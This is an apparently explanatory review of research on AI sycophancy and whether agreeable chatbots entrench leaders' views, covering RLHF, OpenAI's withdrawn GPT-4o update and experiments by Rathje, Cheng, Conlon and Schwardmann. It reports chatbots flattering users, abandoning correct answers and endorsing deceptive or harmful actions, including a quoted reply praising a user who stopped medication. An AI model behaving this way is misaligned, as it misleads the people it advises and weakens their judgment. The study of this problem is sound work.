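# Do agreeable AI advisors make leaders more extreme or more certain?

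## What sycophancy is and what would count as harm to a leader's judgment

In AI research, sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user beyond what the evidence supports. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text how to reply to what a person types. Some of their users run companies and governments. *Do Chatbots Expand or Narrow Leaders Perspectives*, from the Smith School of Business, describes executives who use chatbots to supplement, and sometimes replace, the advice of trusted associates.

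Suppose a president leans towards sanctions against a neighbouring state and asks a chatbot for its opinion of the plan. The chatbot replies that the plan is sound and gives several reasons. The president then meets the leadership group, the few people (often three to fifteen) who jointly make the main decisions. Most of them already favoured sanctions. The president may now want harsher sanctions than before, want the same sanctions but feel surer of them, or not have changed at all.

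Commentators have mostly expected the worse results. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, sees a risk that AI will amplify leaders' biases by repeating their own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". Liu reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (2026) that the Chinese military's newspaper had called for action against models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. These are warnings, and measurements on actual leaders are scarce. The studies below tested either members of the public or the models alone.

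### How a chatbot comes to agree

A chatbot first learns to predict text. Raters then compare pairs of replies to the same message and pick the better one, and a second program, the preference model, learns to score replies by predicting which ones raters would pick. Further training pushes the chatbot towards replies that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters lean towards replies that match their own views, agreement will add to a reply's score.

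*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was the early demonstration of sycophancy. It tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that newer models have since replaced. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested an incorrect answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. The assistants also praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it.

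Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of replies that people had already rated. They described each pair by 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic, and estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but its effect was modest. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and raters also rewarded truthfulness. In a separate test on 266 common misconceptions, crowd-workers usually preferred a reply that corrected the error to a persuasive one that endorsed it, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Those crowd-workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the test measures how well outsiders can spot a convincing falsehood and is weak evidence of how much people enjoy hearing that they are right.

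Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* why a modest preference can still have a large effect. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each possible reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Agreement with false claims rises exactly when agreeing replies tend to get the larger multipliers.

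As a hypothetical example, suppose a model endorses a user's false claim half the time and corrects it half the time, and raters prefer the endorsement in 55 comparisons out of 100. Under the standard formula for turning comparisons into scores, endorsement scores about 0.2 higher than correction. The trained model then endorses the claim 55% of the time at β = 1, about 73% at β = 5, and about 88% at β = 10. The result also depends on how often the model endorsed the claim before this stage. A model that did so only 2% of the time would reach about 5% at β = 5, because there are so few endorsements for training to promote.

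Researchers now dispute how strongly raters favour agreement. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 researchers in the field for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, and 88.7% agreed that RLHF or similar preference training is the primary cause of sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed three large collections of human ratings and found a weaker preference for agreement than that consensus suggests. In all three, the two replies being compared were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often largest when the user was right and agreement was therefore appropriate.

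The exception is a problem for anyone seeking advice about conduct. On moral and interpersonal claims that the researchers judged invalid, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while raters in a collection from five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the ratings without training a model on them, so their result does not rule out the amplification that Shapira and colleagues describe.

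They also found other sources of agreement. Developers increasingly use a second AI to rate replies, and when the researchers had a model write grading instructions for "social harmony", the instructions rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. The profiles were synthetic, but an assistant that stores its user's identity and views uses similar information.

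The best-known public case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon posted examples of extravagant approval, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected several. When one user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." In a post quoted in Axios' *AI sycophancy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that "It glazes too much" ("glazing" is slang for flattery). The company started restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

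In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account published on 2 May, describes how the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it. This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and the company published no technical data that outsiders could use to check the account. It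 closely fits the mechanism above, in which more weight on immediate approval leads to more agreement, but it does not measure whether anyone's opinions changed.

### Four things a sycophantic reply can do

Supporting a user is often correct. If the president's plan is good, a reply that calls it good is accurate, and a chatbot that objected to everything would also be useless. Sycophancy is support beyond what is warranted, and it takes several forms that researchers have not always distinguished.

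The most studied form of sycophancy is agreement on facts. For example, the president says that an earlier round of sanctions brought down a government, which it did not, and the chatbot agrees. Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, count such a reply as sycophantic only if the model answers correctly when the question doesn't include the user's opinion. This rule excludes errors that come from gaps in the model's knowledge.

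Validation of actions means affirming what a person has done or plans to do. For example, the president asks whether recalling the ambassador was justified, and the chatbot says it was. Such questions seldom have an agreed correct answer, so researchers compare the model's answers with other people's. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including when the user described deception or illegality.

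Flattery is praise of the person or the person's work. A reply can flatter without agreeing, for example by admiring the president's strategic instincts while advising against sanctions. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which is whether the model adopts a position, from praise, which is how favourably it evaluates the position or its owner. The two also appear to be separate inside the models, since Vennemeyer and colleagues could increase or decrease one without the other.

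Selective choice of arguments is the hardest of the four to notice, because every sentence in the reply may be true. A chatbot might offer five sound reasons for sanctions and one against, when a fair survey would have found four of each. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured this in conversations with a baseline model, meaning a chatbot with ordinary instructions rather than instructions to be more or less agreeable. The baseline model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's initial leaning than one that opposed it.

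The distinctions affect what a test result means. Ye and colleagues point to two benchmarks that disagree about Google's Gemini. It ranked as the most sycophantic model on a test of whether models abandon correct answers when challenged, and as the least sycophantic on a test of validation and acceptance of the user's framing in personal advice. A company could truthfully report success on one kind of sycophancy without having addressed the other. Of the researchers Ye and colleagues surveyed, 94.3% called sycophancy a significant problem, but they differed widely over which behaviours count as sycophantic. They tended to regard slanted selection of information as no less sycophantic than open agreement. This matters for leaders, who are more likely to ask for an assessment of a policy than to be wrong about a simple fact.

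### Four outcomes that can come apart

"Entrenchment", which discussions of sycophancy often treat as one thing, covers at least four outcomes. Extremity is how far a view or choice lies from the neutral point, in the direction the person already leaned. Confidence is how sure the person is. Accuracy is how well the person's beliefs and choices fit the facts. The fourth, a group outcome, is how much the group's members disagree and whether they say so.

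A hypothetical chief executive has 100 million dollars to divide between an established product and a new one. An even split is the neutral point. The chief executive wants to give the new product 60 million and is 70% sure that this beats an even split, while the finance director argues for 40 million. The best amount for the new product is 70 million, but nobody will know that until much later. The chief executive now consults a chatbot.

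The chief executive might keep the figure at 60 million but become 95% certain of it, in which case only confidence has changed. Or the figure might rise to 80 million with no change in certainty. That choice is more extreme but no less accurate, because 60 and 80 million are equally far from the best figure. The figure and the certainty could also both stay the same while the chatbot repeats a false sales number back to the chief executive, who then believes it is better established than the company's own correct number and so is less accurate about sales. Or the conversation might change nothing in the chief executive's mind, but a passing remark in the meeting that "the AI agrees" leads the finance director to drop the objection, so the group loses its dissent even though no one's opinion has changed.

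Extremity and confidence can move in opposite directions in real data too. The 1,500 people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, who were not selected as leaders, made less polarised choices after talking to the baseline model but felt more confident in them. A study that recorded only their confidence would have looked like evidence of entrenchment, even though their choices suggested the opposite.

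Becoming more extreme, more certain or less divided is not harmful in itself. A more extreme plan is an improvement when the evidence favours drastic action, and confidence becomes overconfidence only when it exceeds accuracy. A group may stop disagreeing because someone made a good argument. It may also stop because of group polarization, in which like-minded people drift towards a stronger version of their shared view, or groupthink, in which they put agreement ahead of testing the plan. Harm to a leader's judgment therefore means a loss of accuracy, certainty that the evidence does not justify, or the disappearance of objections that would have exposed a mistake. Greater extremity is a warning sign of such harm. It gets much of the attention partly because experimenters can measure it on questions such as gun control or sanctions, where there is no agreed right answer to score people against.

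An echo chamber is a setting in which people hear mainly their own views repeated and in which contrary sources are absent or distrusted. Writers first used the term for groups and media, and now also apply it to a single person with a chatbot, as United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* does in its title. By this definition, an agreeable chatbot is not enough to create an echo chamber. A president who hears support for a plan from a chatbot is not in one if the president also hears an intelligence briefing critical of the plan and believes it. A president may also have been in an echo chamber before using the chatbot, if the advisers all share the plan and the president has stopped trusting the intelligence service.

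There are three positions on what happens next. Rathje, Ye and colleagues argue in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) that agreeable AI makes people more extreme and more certain. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that AI advice, even when it flatters, moderates decisions on average because it still contains information the user lacked. The third position is that power is the main cause, because subordinates withhold bad news from powerful people, and powerful people discount the bad news they do hear, whether or not they use a chatbot.

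## The case that agreeable AI entrenches what people already believe

Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist, warns that AI may repeat leaders' assumptions back to them as objective analysis. This warning combines two claims. The first is that a leader's question usually contains the leader's opinion, which an agreeable chatbot will elaborate on instead of testing. The second is that the leader will mistake the reply for an independent assessment. Flattery from a subordinate is easier to discount, because the leader knows that the subordinate wants a promotion. A chatbot has no obvious motive to please, and it writes in the even tone of a briefing paper. If both claims are right, a leader could become more certain of a plan without learning anything new about it, and have less reason to consult someone who might object.

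At least one president has asked a chatbot this kind of question. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Time report that Donald Trump asked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, in December 2025 how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats. Grok answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate, according to an official who was present. US forces seized Maduro the following month, celebrations broke out, and Trump reportedly thought Grok was ingenious. The answer seems to have been accurate, so this is not a clear case of sycophancy, and *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) notes that there is no evidence that the chatbot determined the operation. It also reports that two senior Democrats have asked the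 White House to preserve its official exchanges with chatbots. Those records could show how Trump worded his questions, which is important to Yarhi-Milo's argument.

### Experiments on political opinions

Rathje and colleagues tested the argument on political opinions in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Their three experiments involved 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people in the United States had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the baseline model, a second with a version told to validate their views, and a third with a disagreeable version told to question their views and open them to other perspectives. A control group talked to the chatbot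 about cats and dogs. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and their certainty about it, before and after the conversation. The control group was needed because people may change their answers simply by answering twice. The second experiment repeated the design with 1,019 people and GPT-5, on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that conversations with the validating chatbot increased people's extremity by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04 points. An average change in extremity would move a person who had rated their support for gun control at 80 out of 100 to about 83. That is a small change, but it followed one brief conversation on a subject Americans have argued about for decades.

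The validating chatbot also made people more inclined to think they were better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. In a leader, this could matter as much as the change in opinion, since people who think they are unusually intelligent may see less need for advice. The experiments did not test whether this happens.

The disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect, reducing extremity by 2.28 points and making people less certain. The baseline model did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would. With roughly 270 people in each group of the gun control experiment, they could easily have missed an effect of about a point. Participants consistently preferred the validating chatbot to the disagreeable one, and chose it when given the option.

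The third experiment tested which part of a chatbot's reply changed people's minds. It had 1,183 participants and used Claude and Gemini as well as GPT-5. The researchers dropped the baseline model and split the validating and disagreeable chatbots into versions that supplied facts and versions that only agreed or disagreed. The validating chatbot left people more extreme than the disagreeable one when both supplied facts, but the two did not differ in this respect without facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

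This result narrows the case for entrenchment to the chatbot's selective use of arguments. It also makes the case more worrying, because selective arguments are harder to notice than compliments. A developer who removed only the praise would make the chatbot less enjoyable without making it much safer.

### An audit of 11 models

Leaders also ask for verdicts on their own conduct, such as whether they were right to dismiss a minister or whether an ally has a fair complaint. Cheng and colleagues studied similar questions, but about families, flatmates and friends. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. Newer models have since replaced these. The version of GPT-4o dated from November 2024, so the results do not depend on the unusually flattering update that OpenAI withdrew in April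 2025.

On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases. The headline finding that models did so "49% more often" is ambiguous. As a ratio, it would put the models at about 58% (39 × 1.49). As a difference in percentage points, it would put them at about 88%. The paper's chart settles the matter in favour of percentage points, because it labels each model with its difference from the human rate. It uses the same kind of label for a set of cases where the human rate is zero, and no ratio to zero is possible. The models therefore endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as humans did, and the usual phrasing understates the gap. (The body of the paper gives the average difference as 48.)

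These rates cover only replies that took an explicit side, which the typical model did on 885 of the 3,027 requests. The other replies were neutral or answered without commenting on the action. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they included those replies and counted them in different ways. Still, a user who asks these models for advice will often get no verdict.

Readers had ruled against the poster in all 2,000 posts taken from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Because the models had to choose between two verdicts, random guessing would also have sided with the poster about half the time, so this figure alone cannot separate flattery from poor judgment. Another set contained 6,560 statements about questionable actions, such as pasting a former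 supervisor's signature onto some work and submitting it. Models endorsed 47% of the actions on which they took a side. Two human annotators checked a sample of the statements, and one judged 85% of the actions harmful to endorse while the other judged 97% harmful to endorse.

### Experiments on personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, to test how such approval affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum. In each dilemma, the forum's readers had ruled against the poster, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read either GPT-4o's approving reply or a critical one that agreed with the forum's readers, then rated how right or wrong their behaviour had been and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change.

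In the remaining experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

The table shows the difference between people who received approval and people who received criticism, on scales from 1 to 7. The percentages are relative to the criticism group's average.

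| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dilemma, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

In the imagined dilemmas, approval changed whether people thought they were in the right. The figures imply that people who read the critical reply rated themselves at about 3.3 to 3.6, slightly on the "wrong" side of the midpoint, while those who read the approving reply rated themselves above 5. Participants rated how right their behaviour was, not how sure they felt about it. The result is therefore better evidence of the position they took than of their confidence in it, although Cheng and colleagues describe it as greater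 conviction.

The effect also appeared in the letters people wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. One possible reason is that the approving model's replies focused on the user. In the live chats, fewer than 10% of them mentioned the other person's point of view.

The live chat came closest to ordinary use and produced the smallest effects. Its results are also harder to interpret, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations and had no independent judgment of who was right. Some participants who felt more justified after the chat may have been in the right.

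Participants in the three experiments also rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat and the experiment that varied the tone of the reply, they trusted the approving model 6 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. This evidence suggests that a leader who chooses between advisers based on past conversations would tend to favour the one that agrees.

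### Why agreement passes for objectivity

Yarhi-Milo's argument also requires that leaders mistake agreement for analysis, and participants in both sets of experiments often did. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered the validating chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, participants described the approving model as "objective" and "fair", and such remarks were about as common among people who had talked to it as among those who had talked to the critical model.

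A likely explanation is that people judge how biased a reply is by how far it is from their own view. Someone who favours gun control already thinks the case for it is strong, so a list of arguments for it looks like a fair summary. The wording of the replies also makes the bias harder to notice. In *AI Chatbots and Trust*, Schneier (2026) cites a reply to a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this behaviour "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship. The reply contains no gushing praise, so a reader wary of compliments would find little to discount.

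The experiments do not suggest, however, that approval sways people more when it comes from a machine. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, and the label made no significant difference to how far approval swayed them. Participants trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies lower. Approval had larger effects on those who thought the source was objective, both on their sense of being right and on their willingness to make amends. A flattering adviser who seems honest could presumably do as much damage as a chatbot, though a chatbot approves more often and is available at any hour.

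People can recognise sycophancy when researchers ask them about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher on sycophancy overall than less sycophantic ones, and 2.17 higher on uncritical agreement. Both differences are very large by the standards of psychology. This is compatible with the other findings, because a person may notice that a chatbot agreed with everything and still think it was right to agree. The questionnaire also directed participants' attention to agreement, while an executive reading a reply between meetings has no such prompt.

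In *Digital Yes-Men*, Kwik (2025) recommends training military users to cope with sycophantic AI, arguing that developers can never fully address the problem at the design stage. The experiments suggest that this training should teach users to look for uncritical agreement. Reminding them that a machine wrote the text would probably achieve little.

A leader who wants an independent opinion can become much too confident by mistaking an agreeable adviser for an independent one. Suppose a president is 70% sure that sanctions will work and asks an adviser whose judgment on such questions is right four times out of five. If the adviser agrees, the president should become about 90% sure. But if the adviser would have agreed with whatever the president believed, the agreement carries no information, and the president should stay at 70%. A president who mistakes the second adviser for the first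 becomes 20 points more confident without any new evidence. Formal models of belief show when a listener can avoid this error, but the experiments suggest that many people do not.

### Whether the results apply to ordinary chatbots and to leaders

Most of the large effects come from chatbots instructed to be agreeable, and few leaders would knowingly write such instructions. The baseline model's result in the gun control experiment seriously weakens the claim that ordinary chatbots make people more extreme. So does Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that conversations with a baseline model made choices less polarised on average.

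Cheng and colleagues have a partial answer. They checked that the approving model in the live chat endorsed actions about as often as leading commercial models do. In the imagined dilemmas, GPT-4o wrote the approving replies without being told to flatter. But the researchers picked dilemmas in which GPT-4o disagreed with the human verdict, so these experiments measure the harm when an ordinary model wrongly approves, not the average effect of asking it. An ordinary model may also treat political questions differently from personal ones. It could give both sides of the gun control debate and still tell a user that leaving a sister off the guest list was understandable.

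The evidence that ordinary chatbots raise confidence is stronger. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden pattern with an AI's help. ChatGPT without special instructions inflated their confidence and held back discovery about as much as a version told to be sycophantic. People who received unbiased feedback found the answer five times as often. The task had a correct answer, so the added confidence was clearly unwarranted. If that result holds more widely, ordinary chatbots are more likely to make their users overconfident than extreme.

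The choice of comparison group also inflates some of the numbers. Cheng and colleagues had no group that received neutral advice or no advice. They explain that participants often read "neutral" replies as tacit approval, which made a neutral condition hard to create. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes the comparison model as critical of the user but polite. The gap between the two groups therefore combines the effects of approval and criticism.

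The political experiments show how much a neutral comparison can matter. The validating and disagreeable chatbots ended 4.96 points apart in extremity, but the disagreeable one accounted for 2.28 of those points, or 46%. Without the neutral conversation about cats and dogs, the researchers might have attributed the whole gap to sycophancy. No one knows whether the same proportion applies to the live chat about personal conflicts, but if it did, approval alone would have raised people's belief that they were right by about 0.6 points on the seven-point scale instead of 1.04.

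The right comparison depends on what the leader would otherwise have done. A chief executive who consults a chatbot instead of a candid colleague gains the chatbot's approval and loses the colleague's criticism, so the full gap between the effects of approval and criticism is relevant. If the executive would otherwise have consulted nobody, only the effect of approval counts.

None of the experiments selected people for holding power. Those in the experiments on personal conflicts were English-speaking US residents with an average age of 38, and the researchers kept high-stakes conflicts out of the live chat to avoid distressing them. The effects persisted after Cheng and colleagues controlled for demographics, personality and familiarity with AI, which is some reason to expect similar effects in other people. In the experiment that varied the tone of the reply, people with a favourable attitude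 to AI were more susceptible, so a chief executive who is enthusiastic about AI may be at greater risk than a sceptical one.

Leaders may also phrase their questions in ways that invite agreement. TechTarget contrasts the request "explain why divestment is correct", which contains its own answer, with a request to assess whether to retain, restructure, partner or divest. It argues that executives are particularly exposed because employees do not always voice their concerns. Leaders' access to supporting material could worsen AI's tendency to agree. Iyer describes a test of three models on mathematics and medical advice, in which the models were most likely to abandon a correct answer when the user's objection came with a citation. A minister who pastes in a staff memo supporting their own plan is supplying something similar to a citation.

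However, leaders often know far more about their decisions than a member of the public knows about gun control, and many have staff who check claims before anyone acts on them. Leaders also consult the same source repeatedly, while the experiments measured people right after a single session. A four-point gain in certainty might accumulate over months of daily use, or it might fade once a leader notices that the chatbot has never rejected a plan.

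## The case that AI advice moderates decisions despite its flattery

A chatbot that flatters a president can still tell the president something new. It might call sanctions a sound plan but mention that they would raise fuel prices at home, and the president might then choose milder sanctions. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that AI advice usually works this way, and that its information brings people's views together more than its slant drives them apart. They base this on an experiment with members of the public, in a paper they published in July 2026 and revised in November.

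### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

The experiment involved 1,510 US adults recruited online. They resembled the population in sex and race but were somewhat younger and much better educated (59% had a four-year degree, against 34% of all adults). Each person made ten decisions from a set of 30. Some had a correct answer, such as the tax due on an income of $50,000. Others depended on taste, risk or conscience, such as what to pay for two bags of coffee, how much of $1,000 to put into shares, or how much of a contest winner's prize to pass to the loser.

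For each decision, participants read the problem and said which of two directions they were leaning in. They were then randomly assigned to make their final choice immediately, talk to a baseline chatbot first, or talk to a more sycophantic one first. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and their instructions differed by one sentence, which told the sycophantic one to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. A prewritten opening message, which only 14% of people edited, gave the chatbot the problem and the participant's leaning. After about three minutes of conversation, participants made their final choice and rated how certain they were of it. Everyone made at least three decisions under each condition, so differences between people cannot easily explain the results.

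To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 considerations relevant to the decisions and used another AI model to record which ones the chatbot raised. The baseline model had a bias of 29 percentage points towards considerations that suited the user, compared with 59 points for the more sycophantic model. In an average conversation, 62% of the considerations raised by the baseline model supported the user, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

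Conlon and Schwardmann's main outcome was the gap between the average final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. They measured it in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's choices on a task normally vary. Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. Chatting with the baseline model narrowed it by 0.22, or about a fifth, with both sides moving towards each other by similar amounts. After a chat with the more sycophantic model, the gap was about the same as with no chat.

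Extra sycophancy therefore cancelled the moderating effect but did not reverse it. This also rules out the idea that people moderated their choices because flattery put them off. If that were the reason, the more flattering chatbot would have brought them closer together than the baseline model did.

The baseline model narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in ten of those the narrowing was at least marginally significant on its own. Only the coffee task showed marginally significant divergence, and one such result among 30 tasks could easily be chance. Estimated convergence was smaller on moral tasks, at 0.07 standard deviations compared with 0.16 on the rest, but the moral estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from the estimate for the other tasks.

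Most experts expected the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 84.7% correctly predicted that the baseline model would be sycophantic. When asked to assume it was, 82.3% predicted that it would drive choices apart. Most of those who predicted convergence thought flattery would backfire, leaving only about 4% who expected it for another reason. The experts answered questions about sycophancy before questions about choices, and Conlon and Schwardmann concede that this order may have made the experts more pessimistic.

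### How a slanted reply can moderate a choice

One of the tasks was a version of the dictator game, in which a participant has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The amount sent doubles but has a 10% chance of being lost, so each dollar sent is worth $1.80 to the stranger on average.

Suppose one participant plans to send 50 cents and another plans to send $2. The chatbot tells the first participant that it is reasonable to prioritize one's own needs and that the money might get lost, then mentions that any money that arrives will be doubled. This participant had considered the cost of giving but overlooked the doubling, and raises the gift to 80 cents. The chatbot praises the second participant's generosity and points out the doubling, then mentions the risk of loss. This participant had overlooked that risk, and cuts the gift to $1.80. The chatbot mostly agreed with both participants,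 yet the gap between their gifts fell from $1.50 to $1.

Conlon and Schwardmann chose two real conversations as an illustration. In each, a participant was leaning towards putting little into a fund shared with two strangers. The baseline model expressed sympathy with the first participant, but also pointed out that everyone ends up with less if all hold back, and suggested contributing 40 to 50% as a compromise. That participant put in $1.61 out of $3. The more sycophantic model encouraged the second participant to trust their instincts, and they put in nothing.

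The dictator game example assumes that an overlooked argument has more influence than a familiar one. Conlon and Schwardmann tested for this and found no such difference. Supporting and opposing considerations were about equally associated with people's choices, in opposite directions, and if anything the supporting ones mattered slightly more. They also found no sign that extra time to think caused the convergence, since longer chats did not produce more of it.

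The content of the replies did predict convergence. People converged more when the chatbot stated more checkable facts and, on tasks with a correct answer, when it mentioned a number close to that answer. They converged less when a larger share of its arguments took their side. Flattery mattered least, which fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts, not validation alone, made people more extreme. These are correlations within the experiment, so they support but don't prove the idea that information drives convergence. The convergence is also puzzling, because people should move further in the direction they already favoured if the chatbot offers more supporting than opposing arguments and both kinds carry equal weight.

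### Whether users discount the flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann's answer is that users expect some flattery and subtract it. In their model, the AI has an estimate of the best choice, which it shifts by an amount β towards the user's leaning. The user expects a shift of β̄, removes that amount, and then averages the result with their own prior view, giving the AI's estimate a weight of w. If two users start a distance D apart, the advice changes the gap between them by

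w × [2(β − β̄) − D].

A negative result means convergence. When the AI flatters exactly as much as users expect, β equals β̄ and the gap shrinks by w × D, no matter how sycophantic the AI is.

Two hypothetical chief executives each have 100 million dollars to divide between an established product and a new one. One wants to give the new product 60 million and the other 40 million. The AI estimates that 55 million is best, but to please them it shifts its advice 5 million toward each executive's preference, recommending 60 million to the first and 50 million to the second. Both expect a shift of that size and work back to 55 million. If they give that estimate a weight of one fifth and their original figures four fifths, they end up at 59 and 43 million, and the gap between them falls from 20 million to 16 million.

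If the AI instead shifts its estimate by 15 million dollars while the executives still expect 5 million, they end up at 61 and 41 million, as far apart as they began. This resembles the result for the more sycophantic model. In general, advice drives people apart only when the unexpected part of the flattery exceeds half the original gap, here 10 million dollars.

By the same arithmetic, people can converge without discounting the advice at all. If the two executives took the original advice at face value, they would end up at 60 and 42 million, and the gap would still fall to 18 million. The main result could therefore mean that users discount flattery, or only that the flattery was small compared with their disagreement.

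Conlon and Schwardmann offer frequent users, who may know better how much flattery to expect, as further evidence. People who used AI at least weekly converged by 0.26 standard deviations after talking to the baseline model, compared with 0.10 for people who used it less. But the frequent users also found the chats considerably more useful, and in the paper's theoretical model, giving the AI's advice more weight increases convergence too. Frequent users may therefore trust the chatbot more without being any better at correcting for its slant.

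An experiment on charitable giving casts more doubt on the idea that people discount flattery. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. ChatGPT affirmed the user's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Participants recognised that ChatGPT was more agreeable. Yet the more agreeable an adviser seemed, whether human or AI, the less manipulative participants thought it was. Someone who discounts flattery should be warier of an adviser who always agrees. These ratings suggest the opposite, although they do not measure how much weight people gave to the advice.

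Maier and colleagues also found that the chatbot's recommendations depended heavily on the user. When the researchers gave the decision directly to the chatbot, it donated all £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation with participants, the average was about £37, almost the same as human advisers suggested. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, users can recover the AI's estimate only if they know how far its advice has moved from that estimate. Few users would guess that a chatbot suggesting £37 would itself have given all £97.

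Average donations did not differ significantly between the three groups. This is consistent with the view that flattery does little harm, but the average might also stay the same if people inclined to keep the money kept more of it and people inclined to give gave more. The researchers did not ask the group without advice for an initial preference, so they could not make the main comparison in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

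### People became more certain as their choices converged

The conversations that moderated people's choices also made those people more certain. The table compares each chatbot with no chat, in standard deviations. The first two rows show changes in the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions, and the other rows show changes in the average participant.

| Outcome | Baseline model | More sycophantic model |
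|---|---|---|
| Gap between final choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap in confidence about which direction was right | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Certainty about the final choice, tasks with a correct answer | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about the final choice, other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Size of errors, tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |

On tasks with a correct answer, people who talked to the baseline model had some reason to feel more certain, because their errors shrank. It is unclear whether their certainty rose more than their accuracy justified, since the two are on different scales. On the other 23 tasks, which had no answer key, the added certainty could reflect better reasoning or just hearing someone agree.

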